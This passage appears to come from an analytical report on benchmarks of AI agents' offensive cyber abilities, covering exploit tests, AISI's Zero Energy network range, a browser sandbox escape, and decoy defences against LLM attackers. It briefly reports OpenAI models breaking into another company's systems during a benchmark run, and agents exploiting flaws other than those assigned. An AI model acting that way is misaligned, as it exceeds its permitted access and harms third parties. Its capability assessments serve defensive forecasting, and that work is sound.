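A score of zero is uncertain too. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts at the full budget, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. Several other early models had only five attempts at that budget, and 0 in 5 is compatible with a rate of up to 52%. Those models' true rates were unlikely to be close to 52%, because they also completed few of the steps.

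Comparisons between models need similar caution. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer version in six of ten. If two models had the same true success rate and completed nine of twenty attempts between them, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better, though its success on Cooling Tower, where the older one had failed, adds some support. By the same calculation, a gap at least as large as that between Opus 4.6, which completed no attacks, and the first version of Mythos Preview, which completed three, would occur about 21% of the time if their true success rates were equal.

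The longer trend is much more certain. If two models had the same true success rate, a split as uneven as Opus 4.6's 0 successes and Opus 5's 8 would occur less than once in a thousand times, and one as uneven as Kimi K3's 1 in 10 and Opus 5's 8 in 10 would occur less than once in a hundred. The results therefore show that agents improved greatly between February and July 2026, but they aren't enough to reliably rank models released within a few weeks of each other.

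More attempts would make comparisons between models more reliable. A tester needs about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. At about $85 per attempt, AISI's figure for Opus 4.6, that would cost around $3,600 per model, although newer models may cost considerably more. This seems cheap for a result that governments and companies use to judge how urgent the threat is.

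All the attempts on The Last Ones take place on the same network, so the intervals reflect only chance variation between attempts on that network. An agent that finishes The Last Ones 80% of the time might finish another network of the same size 20% of the time, or always. More attempts on The Last Ones would not show which is true, so agents need to be tested on more networks.

### CyScenarioBench, a second measure

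CyScenarioBench, from Irregular, contains about ten long attack scenarios. Each tests whether an agent can plan a whole operation, adapt when circumstances change and recover from failures. The scenarios also include reactive monitoring and simulated employees, which makes them a harder test of coordination than The Last Ones.

In June 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 7 of 11 scenarios at least once and had succeeded in 28% of attempts on average. It did worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period or decisions under time pressure. Irregular judged it competent at reconnaissance and initial exploitation but unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish.

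Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. Sol's average was previously 28%, and the small change may be because the benchmark now had ten scenarios instead of eleven.

The average seems to have risen both because the newer model completed new scenarios and because it completed familiar ones more often. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the scenarios at least once, and its average implies that it succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at those. GPT-6 Astra completed 90% at least once, and its average implies a success rate of about 66% on those, so it still failed about one attempt in three at scenarios it was able to complete.

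In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate both on short network-attack tasks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were nearly equal at avoiding detection (52% and 51%), so better evasion is unlikely to explain the gain on long scenarios. More reliable individual steps could explain much of it, because small improvements per step add up over a long chain, though better planning may also have contributed.

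Anthropic's models show how much the choice of test matters. The Opus 5 system card, as onyxdigital reports it, gives average success rates on nine of Irregular's scenarios:

- Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 3.3% of attempts.
- Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 24.4%.
- Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 33.7%.
- Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 47.0%.

These rates are not strictly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 59%, because the set of scenarios was different. Opus 5 failed about two in three attempts on Irregular's scenarios, whereas an early version of it finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI had also found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equally good on The Last Ones, but Mythos 5 scored 13 points higher on CyScenarioBench.

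CyScenarioBench suggests that success in long attacks on weakly defended networks still depended heavily on the particular network and task. A forecaster who looked only at The Last Ones in July 2026 might have concluded that the best models had nearly mastered such attacks. CyScenarioBench's averages are also uncertain, because ten scenarios are a small sample of the attacks that matter. If a model's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across scenarios, a different set of ten could easily move the average by 20 points. The improvement from 27% to 59% is more reliable than either figure alone if both models faced the same scenarios.

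## Can agents find and exploit flaws in software they have not seen before?

RangeBench and AISI's ranges rely on known or common weaknesses. An intruder may also meet up-to-date software with no known flaw, or software that keeps a successful exploit contained. Attacking such targets involves four separate difficulties:

- **Exploiting a published flaw.** Software makers announce and fix flaws, but many users install the fixes late. An attacker who reads the announcement knows what is wrong and still has to build a working exploit.
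- **Finding a flaw without a description.** The attacker has only the software and a goal.
- **Working on unfamiliar software.** A model has probably read the code of popular open-source programs during training, along with old reports of their flaws. It is unlikely to have read a company's private code.
- **Getting through layered protections.** A browser, for example, runs web pages inside a sandbox, which limits what a hijacked page can do to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape.

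Agents have improved at all four since 2024. The evidence is strongest for published flaws and weakest for layered protections, where it consists of a few successes and the failure rate is unknown.

### Agents in 2024

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 published flaws, mostly in open-source web software. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) when it had their official descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. The other nine models exploited none. The 87% is the share of flaws exploited at least once in five attempts, and single attempts succeeded 40% of the time.

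Fang and colleagues also checked how often the GPT-4 agent identified the right flaw without the description. It identified five of the 15 but exploited only one of those five, so the descriptions probably helped it build exploits as well as find flaws. More information also raised success in *RangeFactory*'s tests.

The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, so it can't have relied only on memory. But it could search the web, and may have read about those flaws during the test.

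### Exploiting published flaws

The easiest task is to trigger a known flaw, which often just crashes the program. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The best agent in the study succeeded about 20% of the time. By June 2026, leading models scored between 82% and 86%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

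To take control of the program, an attacker must turn the crash into controlled access to its memory, and then into the ability to run any code. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far agents got through these stages on 41 published flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, with its standard protections on. The agent received a description of the flaw, the source code and the developers' fix, and had 300 turns. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

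| Stage reached, of 41 flaws | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Controlled some of the engine's own memory | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the engine's memory protections | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In May 2026, models on general release could often trigger a flaw but almost never take control. GPT-5.5 took control once, using OpenAI's own coding tool. More turns would probably not have helped much, because failed attempts stopped with widely varying amounts of budget left. Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, succeeded under the same limit. In one case it used a technique that Lee and a colleague had dismissed as too complex, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

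Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% for the new model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's launch table, reproduced by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a flaw earns full credit if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts, and otherwise earns partial credit for the stages reached. Sol may therefore have run its own code on fewer than 78.5% of the flaws. Astra's score of 100% means it did so at least once for every flaw.

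*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8, and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent is given an input that triggers a flaw and must exploit that flaw to run code without permission. With the main protections off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

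OpenAI later used a revised version with 869 tasks and a token limit instead of a time limit. In its launch table, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, even though OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls ExploitBench the harder of the two. ExploitBench leaves more protections on and gives the agent less information about the flaw. Scoring explains at least part of the difference, because ExploitGym gives no partial credit and rejects exploits that rely on a flaw other than the one in the task. Some of ExploitGym's flaws may also be impossible to exploit. Nobody has a working exploit for every task, so the highest achievable score is unknown and probably below 100%.

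Small differences between published scores mean little, because test conditions change. Penligent lists earlier Sol scores of 73.5% on ExploitBench and 33.7% on ExploitGym. Sol later scored five points higher on one benchmark and about three points lower on the other. Astra's lead over Sol is much larger than these changes.

### How much comes from memory?

The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and some have published exploits that a model could have seen in training. To stop agents from copying these, Lee and Brumley rerun each exploit several times with the contents of memory rearranged, so any exploit that relies on fixed memory addresses fails. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none received credit.

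This check can't detect every time an agent relies on recall. OpenAI found that in one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used it to run its own code. The exploit worked, so rearranging the software's memory made no difference. OpenAI acknowledges that such recall may have inflated the 100% score.

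ExploitGym would not have counted that success. An AI judge checks the record of each successful attempt to determine whether the agent used the intended flaw. On 58 attempts that people had also labelled, one judge matched the human labels every time and another matched 56. The check lowers the scores substantially. GPT-5.5 ran unauthorised code in 210 tasks, but used a different flaw in 90 of them. Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code in 226 tasks and used a different flaw in 69.

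Wang and colleagues note that agents may already have known about flaws in older software, which could explain some of the rejected attempts. In others, the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it had been given, or occasionally decided that the given flaw was useless and searched elsewhere. Rejecting all of these attempts gives a cleaner measure of how well agents exploit a given flaw, but it also discards some evidence that they can find new ones.

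Testers can also exclude memorised flaws by using ones that became public after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a test, built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to the launch table.

Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the two scores measure different things. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running code. Since 39% of 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws, the figure must be an average over repeated attempts, whereas ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 92% of the flaws. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the newer flaws may also be harder. To measure the effect of memory, OpenAI would have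 to score old and new flaws of similar difficulty in the same way.

The newer test is better evidence of the difference between the two models. Astra succeeded more than three times as often as Sol on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. It also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it can't have learned from published reports.

Even a newly disclosed flaw in V8 is in software that is very familiar to models. SRE-Bench avoids this problem by using 19 privately developed programs, compiled into 262 versions. The agent has to work out how each one functions without seeing the source code. OpenAI reports that, with four attempts, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks and Sol 68.7%. These results clearly show that Astra can analyse programs it has never seen. But the tasks don't require the agent to break into anything, and 19 programs are a small sample of the private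 software that companies use.

### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

Agents were already getting better at finding flaws in 2025. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that finalists' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier. In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. Neither result shows what a general-purpose agent could do alone, because teams had built the competition systems specially for the task and Heelan was an expert using a model as a tool.

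Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests this more directly by giving the agent a real system, a fixed goal and a fixed starting position in each challenge. The systems include phones, routers, databases and widely used software libraries. For example, the agent might start as an ordinary app on a phone and have to read a file that the app isn't allowed to access. The agent proves it succeeded by finding a hidden string, as in capture-the-flag tasks. Irregular doesn't plant flaws, but some challenges use older software with known flaws, and it labels these separately.

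GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Irregular also gives the success rates by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system and a modern phone. Its successful runs also cost much less than Sol's, although the two models have the same price per token. Most Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, though some may have no solution.

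### Why did Astra solve Hard challenges more often than Medium ones?

Chance could explain the nine-point gap. If each percentage is the share of challenges solved, the published totals imply roughly 80 to 125 Medium challenges and 45 to 105 Hard ones. With groups that size, a gap this large would appear about 20 to 30% of the time even if both were equally difficult for Astra. This calculation treats the challenges as independent, but several may involve the same software with different goals, so one flaw could solve more than one. That would make a gap this large even more likely to arise by chance.

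The predictions of difficulty may also be poor. Irregular doesn't know the solution to a challenge, so it has to estimate the difficulty before any model has tried it. It considers factors such as how readable the code is, how closely security researchers have examined it, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the protections are. Some of these may matter less to an agent than to a person. For example, people work more slowly without readable source code, but Astra did very well on SRE-Bench, where it had no source code.

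Sol's results support this explanation, since its success rate was almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges. The categories were therefore of little use for predicting which challenges Sol could solve. They would also have been a poor guide to the next model's gains, which were 49 points on Easy challenges and only 15 on Medium ones. Forecasters would be wrong to assume that agents master one category before they make progress on the next.

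The result for Elite challenges is weak evidence too, because there were only seven, and failing all of them is compatible with a true success rate of up to 41%. Irregular's observation that Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets is more informative, although Irregular doesn't say how many such targets there were.

### When real software changes

Scores from tests on current software are hard to compare over time, because the test changes as developers fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. In June 2026, Irregular reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, but on a later set of 226 it solved 15%. The added challenges may have been easier, or flaws may have become public between the two tests. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, so Astra's 38% should be compared with Sol's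 15%, not Sol's earlier 10%.

An agent that successfully exploits current software may not have discovered the flaw itself. In one challenge, Sol had to run code outside a restricted environment. It looked through the software's public code and noticed a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, so Sol built a working exploit and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. Users had to wait four days for the release that contained the fix.

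The developers had already found this flaw, and Sol only had to recognise what their fix meant. The result may still be more worrying for defenders than a new discovery, because many open-source projects publish fixes before releasing the corrected version. An attacker with a similar agent could use that delay to attack anyone who runs the software.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench also tests whether agents can find flaws without a description. The agent receives the source code of 22 targets inspired by software in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says that all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra broke into 10 targets and Sol into one. Astra did best on runtimes, the software that executes other programs, breaking into four of five. It broke into only five of the 14 programs that read particular file formats. These groups are small, but the overall improvement from Sol to Astra is consistent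 with the FrontierCyber results.

### Getting through several protections

Standard protections still stop many exploits. Wang and colleagues reran the ExploitGym tasks that agents had solved, but with protections on, such as placing a program's code and data at unpredictable memory addresses. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the protections. The researchers repeated only the tasks that each agent had already solved. Agents don't solve the same task every time, so some of the second attempts would have failed even with the protections off. A fairer test would repeat the tasks with the protections on and off and compare how many each agent solved.

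In FrontierCyber, Astra found an unknown flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code inside the affected process. But Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox for the test. With the usual settings, the sandbox would have confined that code, and Astra would have needed another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

The same limit applies to ExploitBench. The test leaves V8's own memory sandbox on, but it runs the engine without the rest of the browser, so the separate sandbox around the browser's processes is missing. Astra's score of 100% therefore doesn't show that it could take over a computer through a web page.

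In a separate test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work but gave no hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, opening a web file in the browser was enough for the attack to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer.

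In a second test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model combined several flaws, while OpenAI's system card says that it found several and used one. If it used only one, the test is evidence that Astra can find flaws in hardened software, but not that it can combine them. Both tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra's cyber capability "Critical".

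The browser attack seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, but both could be true because the targets differed and OpenAI allowed a lot of effort. With 64 helpers working in parallel, 41 hours could amount to about 2,600 hours of agent work. Evidence that models can combine flaws also comes from outside planned tests. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models used at least three unknown flaws to break into another company's systems during a benchmark run.

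These cases show that agents can get through several layers of protection, but not how often. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, and doesn't say whether Astra failed on other targets or in earlier attempts. An attacker who can expect one success in two attempts at this scale is much more dangerous than one who can expect one in fifty. To estimate the rate, testers would need to run an agent with the same budget against several fully protected browsers and report every attempt.

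## Can agents break into a hardened network with no planted route?

An agent attacking a browser has one program to defeat, but in a company network it can choose among many machines, accounts and connections, and one insecure combination may be enough to let it through. Security architects try to remove such combinations. AISI built Zero Energy to test whether an agent could still find one in a network where the designers had planted none.

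Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into such a network and reached the goal in all 23 runs they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. However, a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no security team was watching.

### The network and the goal

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The work took five months. The NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites another outlet's summary.

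The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained set of accounts with its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over the corporate systems doesn't automatically control the research systems. RangeBench had no Windows account systems of this kind.

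The other protections are ones a well-run company might use. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary machines. The systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, so an intruder can't easily read or alter it. Staff use single sign-on, a central login for many services. Endpoint protection on the machines automatically blocks programs and behaviour it recognises as malicious.

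In a press article, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes Zero Energy as a small, weakly defended network. But AISI used those words for its older range, The Last Ones, and contrasted Zero Energy with it.

Each run started on a Kali Linux machine that was connected to the network but had no account in any of the forests. AISI told the model to recover the NT hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account and gave it no hints. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that an intruder can often use in place of the password itself. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that a run counted as a success only if the model supplied the correct hash.

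The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up recently published flaws. They also couldn't have memorised a solution, because AISI had never used the range before.

### The results

The intervals in the table are 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate on this network.

| Model | Successful runs | True success rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
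| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. Mathur says an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower limit on GPT-6 Astra's success rate only to about 62%.

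Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the Astra models and Sol. Even if Sol made only three attempts, two equally capable models would produce a split as uneven as the one between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra less than once in 400 times. Sol's success rate is harder to determine, because even twelve failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and with fewer failures the rate could be higher.

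Sol's failure is also easier to interpret than most failures in tests without a planted route, because the Astra models proved that Zero Energy had a solution.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run broke into the network in 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines reported that time, but the median run took almost three times as long. The median is a better estimate of how long an attack would usually take, although an attacker who runs many attempts at once would benefit from the fastest.

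GPT-6.2 Astra was much more efficient than its predecessor, which was only about two months older. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour (median cost divided by median time), so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

Its success didn't require an exceptionally large number of tokens either. The median run used 73.1 million, so at least half of the runs would have fit within the 100-million-token limit AISI used for The Last Ones.

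### How the models worked

According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they had learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography.

AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the models may be better than previous ones at solving problems on their own, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

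The new range may account for part of the change. The Last Ones contains common weaknesses along a planted path, so a model that could already do original research might never have needed to there. Sol attacked the same network and failed, which is evidence that the models did improve. Running Claude Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would be a useful further check. AISI expects to test models from other companies.

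Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI considered the findings to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

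Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second definition, though it doesn't match it perfectly. The models devised their own approach to a hardened target without human help. But AISI tested them on only one network, told them exactly which credential to obtain, and accidentally let them skip the first stage of the attack. The result supports the rating but isn't enough to establish it alone.

### Earlier limits that the models overcame

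Until December 2026, an agent's success on one of AISI's ranges might have depended on a route the designers had planted. Zero Energy shows that the best agents can complete an attack across several protected systems without one. Guessing that the test had a solution may have encouraged the models to persist, but they still had to find the route.

The runs also show that an attack's length alone no longer makes agents fail, as it often did in Irregular's tests in late 2025. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took at least 42.6 hours. Nobody redirected the model when an idea failed, so it must have recovered from many mistakes or made very few.

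Standard hardening and automated endpoint protection did not stop the attacks either. This is compatible with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, because "hardened" means different things in the two tests. In most of Irregular's challenges the agent has to defeat one particular product, while in Zero Energy it can look for the weakest of many connections. A company could install products that Astra can't break individually and still connect them in a way that lets it in.

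### The router error

The most serious problem with the test was that the range's router was misconfigured. This let a model forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and use them to reach protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that check logins for each domain. AISI had intended the models to compromise the network's external hosts first.

Mathur quotes AISI as calling the resulting position "assumed compromise". Security testers often start from such a position to learn what an intruder could do after getting in. Zero Energy is still good evidence about that stage of an attack, but it doesn't show whether the models could have broken in from outside.

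The error could have had a large effect on the success rate. If a model could get past the external hosts only half the time, its success rate for the whole attack would be about half of what AISI measured. But the external hosts might have been almost no obstacle to the Astra models, in which case the error would have changed little except the time and cost.

The error didn't make the range easy, because Sol failed despite it. The models still had no login credentials, so they had to defeat the internal protections another way.

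The error also limits what the NCSC's review shows, since the reviewers examined the design while the models attacked the network AISI built. Diario TI notes that AISI's own checks missed the mistake. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that agents can defeat a design that experts consider sound, because the fault may have been in the construction.

In another respect, the error makes the test more realistic. Companies also make mistakes when they turn a design into a working network, and they usually have many more devices to configure than AISI did. An agent that can find and use such mistakes is dangerous even if it can't break into a network without them.

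The twelve successes of GPT-6.2 Astra may be less independent than they appear, because the same router error was present every time. If every successful run depended on it, correcting it could sharply reduce the success rate. AISI plans to correct the error and strengthen the isolation between parts of the network. In the next version, agents will start either outside or inside the network, so AISI can measure the break-in and the later stages separately.

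### Missing protections

AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections called virtualization-based security because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. These protections use the processor to separate sensitive memory from the rest of the operating system. One of them, Credential Guard, protects users' login secrets even if an intruder controls the machine.

Credential Guard would make it harder for an agent to steal an administrator's credentials from one computer and use them on another, which might have blocked or delayed an intermediate step. It probably wouldn't have protected the final target, a hash in the domain controllers' account database, because it doesn't cover that database. The absence of Credential Guard made the range easier by an unknown amount, and companies that already use it have some reason to expect better protection than Zero Energy had.

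The systems' latest updates also dated from before September 2026. According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the systems lacked at least ten weeks of security fixes. Any flaws those fixes removed were still there for the models to exploit.

Without internet access, however, the models couldn't read about the fixes and work backwards to the flaws, as Sol had done in one of Irregular's challenges. They would have had to know about a flaw from training or find it themselves. The outdated software probably matters little for a forecast about ordinary companies, many of which are just as far behind on updates, but it matters more for companies that install fixes within days.

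### Missing defenders

The models probably benefited more from the lack of any person or AI system to investigate and respond to alerts than from the missing updates. Agents that experiment on running services tend to cause errors and unusual traffic. A security team could notice these and disconnect the affected machines before the agents finished.

The median times indicate how long such a team would have. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning, and a typical GPT-6 Astra run would fit into a weekend. Companies that monitor their networks only during office hours might therefore notice too late, while a team that works around the clock would have many hours to respond.

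These times come from runs in which the models had no reason to avoid detection. An agent that tried to avoid it might have to work more slowly or give up some of its methods. GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol on Zero Energy, but in Irregular's tests it was hardly better at avoiding detection. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says that attacks like these would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time, according to Diario TI.

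The models' own safeguards were also off. The test measures the models' abilities just as well without them, but a criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account would face refusals and monitoring, and would have to get around them for many hours of obviously hostile activity. Zero Energy provides no evidence about how hard that would be.

### Conditions that could have made the attack harder

The network's small size and simplicity could have made the attack easier or harder. A larger network would probably take an agent more time and money to search, but it also gives administrators more chances to make mistakes. Zero Energy had no old systems that people were afraid to switch off, and no real users who might choose weak passwords or fall for a phishing email. An intruder in a working company would often have these easier options.

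The network was also entirely on the company's premises, which Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling unusual today. Most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and at least part of their security. Attacking those services requires different knowledge, which the range didn't test. There is no good reason to assume the models would do better or worse there.

The narrow goal also has mixed effects. An intruder who wanted to steal research data or shut down a company would have to do more than recover an administrator's hash, although the extra steps are usually easier for someone who controls every Windows system in the domain. But AISI chose a target in one specific part of the network, and a criminal who only wanted money might be satisfied with the files in the corporate part and stop earlier.

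AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by The Jakarta Post. It expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so any improvement would have to appear as lower costs, shorter times or success on harder networks. The test also can't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop the models.

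The measured rate is therefore a fair floor for the models' skill once they are inside a network like this one. It would be a misleading floor for their success in a complete attack on a defended company, because the router error and the lack of a security team could both have made it higher than the rate in such an attack.

### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Haigh argued that the progress of leading models changes the risk for every organisation. Infosecurity Magazine quotes his two main reservations, that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today and that they don't show a model could evade a capable security team.

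Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, and noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many working networks.

This claim is modest, since it would be true even if the share were small, and it is well supported for the later stages of an attack. If agents can take over a network with separate forests, protected administrator accounts and encrypted traffic, they can probably take over some networks without them. The claim is less certain for attacks that begin outside the network, because Zero Energy didn't test the break-in. For those attacks, the NCSC's experience of how companies leave systems exposed to the internet is more relevant than AISI's result.

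The NCSC's advice follows from this difference. Haigh told organisations to remove unnecessary internet access, fix vulnerabilities within hours, and monitor continuously so they can isolate compromised systems. Reducing internet access makes the untested first stage harder, and monitoring enables the defensive response that Zero Energy lacked. He also advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

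Haigh expects the safeguards on commercial models to offer less protection over time. He predicted that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would probably match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind the leading models. Astra came out in September 2026, so that estimate alone would suggest January to March 2027.

That date is uncertain, because a lag measured during one period may not last. AISI cautioned in its study of open-weight models that the lag it had measured did not predict whether these models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's one success on The Last Ones, three months after Mythos Preview's first, is some evidence that they can. An open-weight model that solved Zero Energy even one time in ten would still be useful to an attacker who could afford repeated attempts,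 and its developer could not monitor or stop those attempts.

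## What happens when feedback is noisy or someone is defending the network?

An agent needs clear feedback to choose its next command. In a capture-the-flag task, it learns immediately whether it has solved the puzzle. On a working network, a failed login may mean the password was wrong, the machine was slow, or someone has just changed the password. A mistake may also raise an alarm. Zero Energy tested little of this because it had no security team.

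Feedback can mislead an agent for different reasons. Accidental noise comes from ordinary faults, such as dropped connections, vague error messages and tools that hang. Defenders can also use deception, planting fake machines, files or passwords to waste an intruder's time or expose them. In an active response, a defender changes the network during the attack, so what the agent learned earlier may no longer be true.

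### Accidental noise

None of the experiments described here deliberately varied how reliable an agent's tools were, so they offer only incidental evidence about accidental noise. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a commercial practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags. The best run found eight flags, but eight of the runs ended with one or none because the connection dropped or a tool hung.

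These faults are weak evidence about the model's skill, and an attacker could reconnect and start again. A more persistent problem in sessions of more than eight hours was that the scaffold, when condensing the agent's history, discarded passwords the agent had already found. The agent then repeated old scans and attacks.

### Decoys

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested deception more systematically in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. They built a defence for web applications in which a language model reads the application's code before any attack and plans fake pages and fake passwords. During an attack, a router detects visitors who touch a decoy or send an obvious attack to a part of the application that the model had identified as a likely target. It then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

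The researchers tested two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and the attack framework ARTEX running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies used ARTEX in real intrusions in 2026.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

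With the decoys in place, ARTEX could still write working exploits, but it used them on the wrong target. Its exploits succeeded against the copy in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests.

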